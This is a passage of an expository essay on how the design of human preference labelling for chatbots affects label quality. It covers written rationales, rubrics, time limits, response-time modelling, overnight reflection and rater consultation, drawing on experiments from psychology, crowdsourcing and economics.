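The evidence for free text is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling experiment in which asking for written justifications did not by itself make workers more accurate. In a 2016 experiment on a language task, workers justified their answers, then saw an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on extra labels would have raised it more. An earlier project that required open-ended comments received a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

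A company can still learn things from free text that it cannot learn from an excerpt. One reviewer changed a page about adopting dogs from "Definitely Relevant" to "Probably Relevant" because it listed Australian rescue organisations and the reviewer thought the searcher was probably American, although the search description did not mention a country. The label alone would have looked like a small difference of opinion, and no sentence on the page would have shown what the reviewer had assumed about the searcher. Several workers asked for a comment box for reasons like this.

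Speed is another obstacle to applying the web-page result to chatbots. At the reading pace that de Langis and colleagues recorded, a person reads about 90 words in 29 seconds. The experienced workers must have skimmed for a relevant passage, which is a sensible way to judge whether a page is on topic but doesn't work for comparing two long answers.

The tasks also differ in what the rater has to find. A single passage about adopting dogs is enough to show that a page is relevant, so asking for an excerpt directs the rater to the evidence that settles the question. An excerpt can likewise show that the deposit letter has the wrong date, but no single passage settles how to judge the letter's tone.

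### Jam, courses and posters

For *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five brands of strawberry jam that experts for Consumer Reports had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had explained their preferences and 0.55 for those who had not.

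In a second experiment, students chose which psychology courses to take. One group wrote down their reasons, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a third did neither. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the third's. According to Wilson and Schooler, people who look for reasons notice the features that are easiest to name and give them too much weight, while people who rate every feature find something good and something bad about each option, so the options start to look alike.

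These results don't quite show that explaining makes preferences worse. A student who likes the 32nd-ranked jam hasn't made the kind of mistake a worker makes by calling a page about pigs relevant to dog adoption. If the students who gave reasons had simply discovered that their tastes differed from those of the Consumer Reports experts, their ratings would also have correlated less with the experts' ratings.

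Wilson, Schooler and four colleagues addressed this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). They let about 40 female students choose a poster to take home. Some posters reproduced paintings by artists such as Monet and van Gogh, and others were humorous. Of the students who first wrote down what they liked and disliked about the posters, 36% took a humorous one, compared with 5% of the students who did not. Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the rest.

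The standard here is the chooser's own later opinion, so nobody has to decide which poster is better. The psychologists' explanation is that it is easier to say what is funny about a humorous poster than what is appealing about a Monet, so the students chose according to what they could put into words. Their original taste returned once the reasons had faded.

However, the experiment had only about 20 students in each group, so the gap between 5% and 36% amounts to about seven people. This is unlikely to be pure chance, but the true effect could be much smaller. The students were also choosing something for themselves, whereas a rater judges an answer for an imagined user and is not affected by the choice.

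A related experiment shows that the problem extends beyond matters of taste. In 1999 the psychologists Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked basketball fans to predict the results of tournament games. Fans who first listed their reasons picked fewer winners than fans told not to analyse theirs. A prediction, like a label on a web page, is right or wrong. But the fans had no text containing the answer, and much of what they knew about the teams was probably hard to put into words.

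Whether a rationale helps may depend more on whether the rater can find and point to whatever decides the matter. The usual distinction between fact and taste does not fully predict when a rationale will help.

The poster study suggests a way to test how explaining affects chatbot ratings. A company could randomly assign raters to explain their choices or not, then see which group more often stood by its labels some weeks later, when nobody had to explain. The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could not show the effect of explaining, because notes were optional.

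### Scoring criteria before choosing

A company can give raters a list of reasons to consider instead of having them find their own. Quan ran a small test of this on Chinese-language writing by chatbots. He randomly divided 200 pairs of answers into two groups. For one group, three raters only said which answer they preferred. For the other, they first scored each answer for how well it matched the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. With the criteria, agreement on the overall verdict was about five percentage points higher and the work took roughly 10% longer. Quan explains that the added time was small because raters spend most of their time reading the request and the answers, which they have to do either way.

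With only 100 pairs in each group, a gap of up to about nine points could easily arise by chance. The two groups also contained different pairs, so one may have been easier. Even a real gain might only mean that raters were adding up the same five scores. For instance, readers of a story may care most about whether it surprised them, which none of Quan's criteria covers.

*RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, gave student raters a list of qualities that might matter for each request, some of them generated by the AI model Claude 3 Opus. The students picked the five they thought most important before judging the answers. They agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful, which is within the usual range for preference data, and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. No group rated without a list, so these figures can't show whether the lists helped.

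A rater may also form an overall impression first and fill in the scores to match, which researchers on essay marking call a halo effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports signs of it in ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different request, and compared the errors raters marked in them with those marked in ordinary answers. The results suggested that raters struggled to judge particular kinds of error separately from the overall quality of the answer. Showing raters the criteria before they read anything did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that a rater who dislikes an answer at first glance becomes more willing to find errors in it.

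The same study provides another reason to use criteria. When the researchers compared overall scores with the errors that raters had marked, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Raters who give only an overall verdict may therefore notice a false statement and barely penalise it. A separate question about accuracy at least records the error.

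### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The largest study comparing pairwise choice with rubric scoring among experts comes from law. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge work on 30 tasks, such as summarising the restrictions on a company between signing and closing a merger. The lawyers chose the better of two answers for some tasks and, for others, scored each answer against a rubric, a detailed list of points that legal experts had written for that task.

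The researchers needed a standard that did not depend on either method. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers to each task after instructing it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. They then checked how often the lawyers favoured the answer that was supposed to be better:

| | Direct preference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the supposedly better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
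| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Chance would give 50%, so the rubrics barely distinguished the answers, and using them took more than twice as long. Part of the reason is that two answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons. This resembles what happened to the students who evaluated every attribute of every course, although here the rubric items may have been the problem. The model's instructions varied qualities such as analytical depth and nuance, but the rubrics were written for each task before the experiment and may not have rewarded those qualities.

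The lawyers' direct preferences also had a weakness, because the supposedly better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

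If lengthening the weaker answer only reversed the effect of length, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time when both were equally long, halfway between the two results. Length would then account for two-thirds of their original advantage over a coin toss. This estimate may exaggerate the bias, because the longer versions of the weaker answers may have included useful analysis that the shorter ones lacked. Still, lawyers who choose without explaining evidently respond to length or to something that comes with it.

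Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the altered answers, so it is unknown whether direct preference would still do better if length gave no clue. They also chose the preferred answers by assuming that a model told to write excellent work did so. When they checked this with GPT-5.4, it picked the excellent answer over the good one only 69 times out of 100.

The experiment also did not test the arrangement that matters most for rationales, in which annotators score the criteria and then give their own verdict. The researchers worked out which answer the lawyers using the rubric preferred from their scores, without asking them. Quan's raters did give their own verdict after scoring, so they could override the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest testing this combination, with a rubric that informs the lawyer's choice instead of replacing it.

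### When only one verdict needs a reason

Some projects could save time by asking for reasons only when they are most useful, such as when a rater finds fault with an answer. But this makes one verdict more work than the other. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for an excerpt only when a worker called a page relevant, but decided against it because workers might then choose "not relevant" more often to avoid the extra step.

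If raters of chatbot answers had to explain only their criticisms, they would have a financial incentive to report fewer faults. Suppose a task takes one minute, explaining a fault takes another, and the pay is the same either way. A rater who never reports a fault would earn twice as much per hour as one who reports a fault in every task.

Raters who keep quiet about mistakes they notice could also make the data look better by raising agreement. Suppose an answer contains a mistake that each of two raters has a 60% chance of noticing. If both report whatever they notice, they will agree on whether the answer has a fault 52% of the time. If two-thirds of the raters who notice the mistake keep quiet, each reports it only 20% of the time, and agreement rises to 68%.

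Requiring a reason for every verdict does not fully solve the problem, because some verdicts are harder to justify. A worker can prove that a page is relevant by quoting one good passage, but no single passage can prove that a whole page is irrelevant. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, one worker who had judged that a page was not the homepage of a radio programme could only paste in an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player. Others repeatedly wrote "N/A". The researchers had also provided a stock phrase for pages made up mostly of images, where the text did not help. Workers used it in about 10% of cases, sometimes apparently because they could not prove that a page was irrelevant.

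Preference raters can quote a false statement in an answer, but not a warning that the answer should have included. If they have to support their choice with an excerpt, they may therefore penalise errors more consistently than omissions and favour short answers that say little.

### Faults that an AI model points out

A company can spare raters the work of writing criticism by having an AI model write it, but this pushes raters in the opposite direction. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) had people with a relevant education rate chatbot answers about climate change on eight qualities, including tone, accuracy and completeness. Raters could also mark specific problems under each quality. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a short critique assessing whether the answer was satisfactory. Critiques of substance, rather than presentation, included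 quotations from Wikipedia.

Raters who saw the critiques reported more problems. To test whether the problems were real, the researchers wrote 30 examples that each contained a known fault. A majority of three raters found 23 of the faults (77%) with the critiques and 18 (60%) without them.

This result is promising, but every example in the test contained a fault, so a rater who objected to everything would have found all 30. Without sound answers, the test could not show how often a critique persuades raters of a fault that does not exist. Bulian and colleagues raise this danger and say that the critiques may help with some kinds of problem and not others.

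Raters who found a critique unhelpful gave the answer a higher score, which offers some reassurance that they did not follow the critiques blindly. But they may simply have liked the answer and been annoyed to see it criticised. More encouragingly, raters who had worked with critiques before found more problems than newcomers did, even when they no longer saw any critiques. They may have learned what to look for, although they may also have become more inclined to find fault.

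A rater who reads a critique and then writes a reason will probably repeat some of it. Kutlu and colleagues warned in 2020 that even good machine-suggested excerpts might lead workers to accept worse reasons than they would have found alone. The company would then have a human label and a human explanation that both came partly from the model. If several raters see the same critique, their explanations will also resemble one another, and anyone using McDonnell and colleagues' filter would mistake that resemblance for a sign of care.

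### Reasons that come after the choice

Even a rater who works without AI may choose first and look for a reason afterwards. For example, a worker could decide at a glance that a web page was relevant and then search it for a sentence containing the word "dog". The label and excerpt in the finished record would not show which came first.

A reason written to support a label already chosen can still be useful. The worker may look for a supporting sentence and find none, and a reviewer can check any sentence the worker cites, whatever the motive for choosing it. But the reason is weak evidence of why the worker chose the label. This matters for any company that studies the reasons to learn what people value, or that trains a model on their text.

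Chatbots have made the problem worse since McDonnell and colleagues ran their experiment. If a chatbot picks out a sentence to support a label, the sentence will pass an automatic check because it is on the page. It will also contain none of the AI-style prose that reviewers look for in the work of OpenAI's contractors. Very fast completion might still reveal cheating, but the experienced workers of 2016 needed only 29 seconds.

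## Whether more time changes the judgment

In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, experienced workers who copied excerpts from web pages took 29 seconds a page. Those times do not show whether a full minute would have produced better labels, because the workers decided when to stop.

### Time taken and time allowed

People spend longer on hard questions and still get more of them wrong. Suppose raters take one minute over an easy pair of answers and pick the better one 90% of the time, but take three minutes over a hard pair and pick the better one 65% of the time. The slower labels are less accurate, yet an extra minute might still raise accuracy by five percentage points on both kinds of pair. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to set the time themselves, ideally by giving similar raters different limits on the same pairs.

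Time taken also depends on who is reading. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the same 60 pairs of 450-word stories and scored them on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. A fast rater is not necessarily careless. One of the quicker raters was an English major and professional reader, and leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out much slower ones. Recorded times also include breaks. When Yang and colleagues added up their lawyers' hours, they left out 56 records of more than 30 minutes.

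Very short times are more informative about accuracy than longer ones. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) paid workers $4 to judge whether each of 30 documents was relevant to a search. Everyone who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds a document, was less than 80% accurate. Most of those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds were anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate, so time was a poor guide to accuracy in that range.

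### Thirty seconds per document

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) ran the most thorough experiments with assigned time limits. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, they report that limiting the time improved crowd workers' judgments, and that 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail.

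Workers in the United States and India graded news documents on a four-level scale, from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers compared the grades with those of six master's students in information studies and with yes-or-no labels from NIST. These two sets of gold labels did not fully match each other either, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.77 depending on which of the four levels counted as relevant.

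The first experiment had no time limit. Half the judgments took 13 seconds or less, and about 80% took under 35 seconds. Agreement with the students was highest for judgments that took 5 to 25 seconds, and lower for faster or slower ones. The time taken was unrelated to the document's length or topic. When the researchers combined the grades of five workers, kappa with the students was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers.

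In the second experiment, each document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, but workers could answer before or after it disappeared. For American workers, kappa was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. Kappa was probably low at 30 seconds because workers were inexperienced. They all judged those documents first, and the first experiment had shown that people's first two judgments tend to be worse. Three seconds was evidently too short. Maddalena concludes that seven seconds was also too short, but the American figures hardly support this.

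The third experiment gave each worker the same time limit throughout, either 15 or 30 seconds, to remove the problem of order. It used the documents from the first experiment. Average kappa with the students was 0.50 at 15 seconds and 0.48 at 30, almost the same as without a limit. With the NIST labels it was 0.37 at 15 seconds and 0.33 at 30. The thesis's table gives kappas of 0.34 and 0.36 for the first experiment's combined labels, so there was a small gain at 15 seconds and none at 30. The thesis nevertheless describes a clear improvement, giving the first experiment's kappas as 0.28 and 0.24.

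In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed each document for a fixed period, and workers could not move on early. They kept the total viewing time for each document at 150 seconds across workers, so fewer workers saw each document when it was displayed for longer.

| Display time (seconds) | Workers per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
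| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Averaged across the two countries, display times of 25 and 30 seconds gave the best results, but the figures are noisy. With about 40 documents, agreement on one more raises kappa by about 0.03, so the best time could easily be somewhat shorter or longer. When the researchers used three workers at every display time, quality rose up to about 30 seconds and then levelled off, which suggests that the decline in the table after 30 seconds is mostly due to having fewer workers.

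### Why a limit might help

Maddalena suggests that a generous time limit leads to distraction or attracts lazy workers, and assumes that people who took more than 30 seconds over a judgment were doing something else at the same time. People may also concentrate more when a document is about to disappear.

The improvement probably came instead from making workers spend a minimum time. At 30 seconds, American workers had a kappa of 0.61 when they had to wait for the full period, but only 0.47 when they could answer early, so the cap alone achieved little. Without any limit, half of them had taken 13 seconds or less and three-quarters had taken under 28, so a fixed display of 30 seconds made most people spend longer than they would have chosen.

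This explanation doesn't easily account for the Indian workers, who barely improved, from 0.48 to 0.50. With fixed displays of 13.7 and 16.7 seconds they scored 0.48 and 0.34, no better than the 0.50 they reached with a 15-second cap. The thesis says fixed displays were clearly better at these times too, but that was true only of the Americans. Making people wait may help those who would otherwise rush, but it can't supply background knowledge or fluent English. Workers also did worse on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet damage to the eyes, and Maddalena thinks tight limits may suit general topics better.

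In a later University of Waterloo thesis, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) gave participants 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge a document. Tighter limits made them faster without significantly changing the quality of their judgments. Participants did as well or better when they saw only a paragraph that a program had picked out as the most relevant part. If one paragraph is enough to judge a document, a rater who finds it quickly gains nothing from extra time.

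Unlike these participants, the crowd workers in Hui and Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2017) compared two texts, judging which document was more relevant to a search. Some workers had to pick one, while others could call a tie. The time they took and the quality of their judgments differed between the two formats. Only the forced choices were transitive, meaning that if workers put A above B and B above C, they also put A above C. Hui and Berberich did not set time limits, so their work can't show what more time would do. However, a time allowance based on one format may not suit the other.

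Comparing chatbot answers also takes much longer than judging a single document. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult request. The average rose to 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. With a 30-second limit, they would not have finished reading either answer.

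### Timers and reliance on AI advice

A timer can change how people work even if they can continue after it runs out. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each patient. It turned red at zero, but they could carry on.

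In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with a clock shown in every other block. Those who had no AI advice scored 0.58 without the clock and 0.59 with it, where 1 means always choosing the best medicine. The similar scores are weak evidence that time pressure does no harm, because people who had worked against the clock kept the same pace after it disappeared. The blocks without a clock therefore did not show how they would have worked if they had never seen one.

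The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new participants, who either had the clock for a whole 20-minute session or never saw it. This time, unaided participants scored 0.66 without the clock and 0.51 with it, and their average time per patient fell from 86 seconds to 44. Each unaided group had only about 20 people, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. A company that tests a longer allowance on raters who are used to a short one could repeat the first experiment's mistake, because the raters may keep hurrying.

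Other participants received a recommendation from an AI system that would have scored 0.70 on its own. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as how often people gave the system's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| | Score without clock | Score with clock | Overreliance without clock | Overreliance with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice before the person answers | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
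| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the system's advice first repeated many more of its mistakes, but they lost little accuracy because the system was usually right. A company that measured only accuracy would not notice that its hurried staff were taking more answers from the system instead of using their own judgment.

Raters who see an AI-written critique or secretly consult a chatbot are in a similar position. Asking for a verdict before showing the advice seems to limit the effect. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had less time to revise a first answer after seeing the advice usually relied on it less.

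No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how long raters may spend comparing AI answers. The closest is probably *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), in which researchers gave people either enough or too little time for a task that involved judging sources. People with enough time were better at assessing a source's relevance, its trustworthiness and which side it took. But among those with enough time, people who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those who had none. Extra time may help raters less if they spend it asking a chatbot.

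### How people read the answers they compare

The best evidence on preference labels is the mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues, in which participants read blurred answers at their own pace. Overall agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25). Participants who disagreed had read more slowly, but only by about six seconds over two answers of average length.

Participants went back to text they had already read in 54% of the comparisons, and those who agreed did so more often. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of cases, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the user's request in 26%. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a last check before submitting. If so, participants were mostly confirming a choice and would have been less likely to find a fault in the answer they rejected.

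In about 18% of comparisons, participants went back and forth between the two answers. This was more common among those who disagreed, and the researchers take it as a sign of indecision. A company therefore can't treat all re-reading as a sign of care, since repeated switching may mean that the choice was close and a single look back at the favourite may mean that it was easy.

These are all correlations, so telling raters to re-read might not raise agreement. A longer allowance might not make them read the answers to the end, either. Participants had no time limit and still skipped words near the end, although flat pay for ten pairs gave them a reason to hurry. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which would give raters a reason to read them.

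### Response time as a measure of preference

Some researchers want to use raters' response times to estimate the strength of each preference, because people tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close. This would require no extra work from raters.

The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain simple choices. It describes a person who gathers evidence moment by moment. The evidence is noisy, but on balance it favours the option that the person values more. The person keeps a running total and chooses when it reaches a threshold on either side. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for a simple version:

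P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

Here d is the difference in value between the answers, a is the threshold, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When d is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward-model training, with a score difference of 2ad. With a threshold of 1 and time in arbitrary units, the two formulas give:

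| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Timing is most useful in the last two rows. A developer would need hundreds of labels on the same pair to tell a 98.2% preference from a 99.97% one, but the average decision time for the stronger preference is half as long. For weak preferences, the choices are more informative and timing adds little.

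The threshold stands for caution, and a timer might lower it. For the pair that raters decide 75% to 25%, halving the threshold cuts decision time to about a quarter, but only 63% choose the preferred answer. The reward model would then learn a score difference of 0.55 instead of 1.10. Doubling the threshold raises the share to 90% but more than triples the decision time. In this simple model of decisions, extra time makes people follow their leaning more consistently and never reverses it. That may fairly describe someone choosing between two snacks, but the model doesn't account for a rater who finds the wrong date in the deposit letter after two minutes, a discovery that changes the value of the answer.

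Using response times in reward learning has worked well where the times are simulated or the choices are quick. The 2024 work found large gains in simulations based on three real datasets. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) introduced a method for training reward models on both choices and response times, which beat training on choices alone in tests on image preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues mathematically that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from choices alone, but can if it also has the rater's response times.

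The formulas are harder to apply to text. They describe the time spent deciding, but measured response times also include reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in an image as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. When a comparison takes seven minutes, differences in reading time can easily exceed a few seconds of hesitation.

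In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank each rater's comparisons separately, from quickest to slowest, which avoids comparing fast readers with slow ones. They then train the reward model to give the quicker comparisons larger score differences. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61 to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot answers, it performed poorly even after the researchers also grouped the comparisons by length.

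The response times seem to be at fault, because the same method improved the model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by three percentage points when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much the four raters agreed. They suspect that the MultiPref times were uninformative because raters also had to state the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choice. A company that asks for rationales may therefore spoil its timing data unless it records when the rater first settles on an answer. Time limits would also distort the data, since a maximum cuts slow decisions short and a minimum hides which decisions were fast.

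### A night to think

Economists have tested a much longer time allowance on questions with no right answer. They value something that people can't yet buy, such as a new water supply, by describing it in interviews and asking respondents what they would pay. In some of these surveys, a random half of the respondents had a night to think before answering.

*Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) reviews studies of whether time to think changes what people offer to pay. The first such study, by the economist Dale Whittington and colleagues, took place in Nigeria and was published in 1992. Respondents who had a night to think offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private water connections than those who answered at once. A study of sanitation in the Philippines also found lower offers. A 1993 study in Ghana found no reliable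 effect; time to think reduced offers for sewer connections only among households that already had piped water. In London, 111 students considered a donation to an environmental programme, and those who had a week to decide offered less and were surer of their answers.

Cook and colleagues then combined surveys about cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Mozambique, Vietnam and Bangladesh. A night to think lowered the average amount people would pay by about 40% and made them more certain. Most also consulted their spouse or family that evening, so the surveys tested time and consultation together.

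The Vietnamese survey comes closest to preference annotation. *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (Cook, Whittington and colleagues, 2007) reports on 400 people in Hue who made six choices between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither. The vaccines differed in price, effectiveness and how long they lasted. Half the people kept the choice cards overnight before answering. They were less likely to contradict themselves, for instance by reversing a preference when the same question came up again, but such mistakes were rare in both groups. They also responded more strongly to price and quality, and would pay less on average. The researchers finished interviewing the people who answered at once before starting on the others. Hearing about the survey from a neighbour would only have given someone in the second group longer to think, but anything else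 that changed in between could have affected the comparison.

Some of the fall in these surveys may come from carelessness rather than a change of mind. Suppose only 10% of people would really buy a vaccine at a high price. If one person in five answers at random, about 18% will say yes. If a night to think removed the random answers, apparent demand would fall to 10% without anyone's preference changing. The Philippine study offers some support for this, since people who answered at once offered more when the interviewer started from a higher price, but those who had time to think did not.

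Cook, Jeuland and colleagues list other possible causes. An interviewer has just spent up to half an hour describing the vaccine, so respondents may forget their other expenses or want to please the interviewer. By the next day they may have remembered their budget, gathered information or worked out what they want. Raters have no household budget to consider and no interviewer in the room, but they too have just read an answer that a model wrote to appeal to them, and they may like it less the next day.

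These surveys also show a limit of test-retest agreement. Economists who repeated the same survey weeks, months or years later mostly found that average answers had hardly changed. In Bangladesh, 80% of respondents said after six months that they would answer the same way. People can evidently give the same quick answer twice and still give a different one after a night's thought. If a rater repeats a label under the same time limit, that shows only that the label is stable under that limit.

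It is less certain whether the slower answers are better. Economists like them because people tend to promise more in surveys than they later pay, and lower offers would narrow that gap. The vaccines were not on sale, so nobody could compare the answers with purchases.

### Which comparisons need more time

A longer time limit can only help raters who run out of time under the current one. In Maddalena's experiment with no time limit, four in five judgments took less than 35 seconds, so raising a limit from 35 seconds to a minute could have affected at most the remaining fifth.

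The case for more time is strongest when a rater compares two long answers full of claims that can be looked up. At the pace de Langis and colleagues recorded, reading two 500-word answers takes just over five minutes. If each answer makes three claims worth checking, and each check takes a minute, the rater needs more than eleven minutes in total. The five-minute limits that some contractors reported would run out before the first check. The rater would then have to judge by tone, length and confidence. Other raters might do the same, which would keep agreement fairly high.

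Raters probably need more time for technical answers too, but it helps only those with the skills to check them. A programmer can run the code in both answers, whereas someone who can't program gains little from an extra ten minutes. Raters rarely miss errors in short answers for lack of time. Counting thirty days from 3 March takes a few seconds, and a rater who misses the mistake in the deposit letter has usually not thought to count. Prompting raters to check dates would cost less than giving them a longer allowance and would probably catch more errors.

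On matters of taste, a few extra minutes may do little beyond making close choices slightly more consistent. A delay until the next day could change the labels themselves, if it affects judgments of chatbot answers in anything like the way it affects judgments of vaccines and water taps. A company could test this cheaply by showing raters a sample of yesterday's pairs without their earlier labels. The test would need a second group that repeats the task within the hour, to separate the effect of waiting overnight from ordinary changes of mind.

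## Whether consultation corrects errors or spreads them

The vaccine surveys could not separate the effect of thinking overnight from the effect of talking to family. Experiments with crowd workers, eye doctors and chess players show the effect of consultation more clearly, because they recorded what each person thought before hearing from anyone else.

To be worthwhile, consultation has to beat a majority vote of independent raters. As before, if three such raters are each right on 70% of pairs, their majority label is right on 78.4% of pairs, and any two of them agree on 58%. If they then see one another's labels and the odd one out always gives in, agreement rises to 100% and each rater's accuracy rises to 78.4%, but the majority label on every pair stays the same. Consultation improves on voting only when a correct minority wins the others over, and it does worse when a correct majority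 gives up its answer.

### Seeing only the other answers

Raters have the least contact when they see each other's verdicts without any reasons. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this by asking 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year, answering each question five times. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

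For example, if four people guess 100, 140, 200 and 360, their average is 200. If each then moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 150, 170, 200 and 280, and the average is still 200. If the true figure is 300, it falls within the range of the original guesses but outside the range of the revised ones. Someone who sees only the revised guesses would think that the group mostly agrees and has ruled out 300.

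Experts respond to bare scores too. For *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues had 277 faculty members at US medical schools score early-stage research proposals. They then showed each reviewer made-up scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers" and let the reviewer revise. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than the rest. The made-up scores contained no information about the proposals, so the differences reflect how readily people defer. When reviewers like these converge, the final score will be closer to the opinion of whoever defers least.

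### One written counterargument

Adding a reason gives the rater something to check. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, built a system in which crowd workers exchange arguments without ever being online together. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The rules were less obvious than they sound. A national politician counted as having lived in the country, for instance, but someone who merely worked in a city did not count as having lived there. Each worker went through these steps:

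1. The worker reads the sentence and answers true or false.
2. If nobody has yet argued for that answer, the worker explains it in a text box.
3. If an earlier worker has argued for the opposite answer, the system tells the worker that someone disagrees and shows that argument.
4. The worker keeps the answer or changes it, and earns a 5-cent bonus if the final answer is right.

If a worker switches sides right after writing an argument, the system discards the argument on the grounds that its author did not find it convincing enough.

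In one experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, 51 workers only answered, and 116 others answered, explained their answers and then read a counterargument. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71%. But the second group had already reached 66% before reading any counterarguments, so more than half of the gain came with the request for an explanation. As with McDonnell and colleagues' excerpts, that request may have made people think or put off careless workers. Drop-out rates were similar in the two groups, but Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the request had put off careless workers.

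Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after seeing another worker's counterargument, and 46% of the time after seeing a more persuasively written one by the researchers. But the researchers found no reliable difference in the share of changes that led to the right answer. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Showing workers an argument for each side before they answered did not help them either.

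Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by selecting workers who were harder to fool. They scored each worker's written explanations with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. Among workers whose explanations were usually more complex than average, accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read counterarguments. The formula is now a poor filter because workers can use chatbots to write their explanations.

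MicroTalk with selected workers reached 84% accuracy. For the same money, a majority vote over more independent answers reached 58%, and a statistical method that gives reliable workers more weight reached 64%. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers, because most people were wrong on many of these sentences. Without the selection, though, MicroTalk did no better than six independent answers at a budget of 30 cents a sentence.

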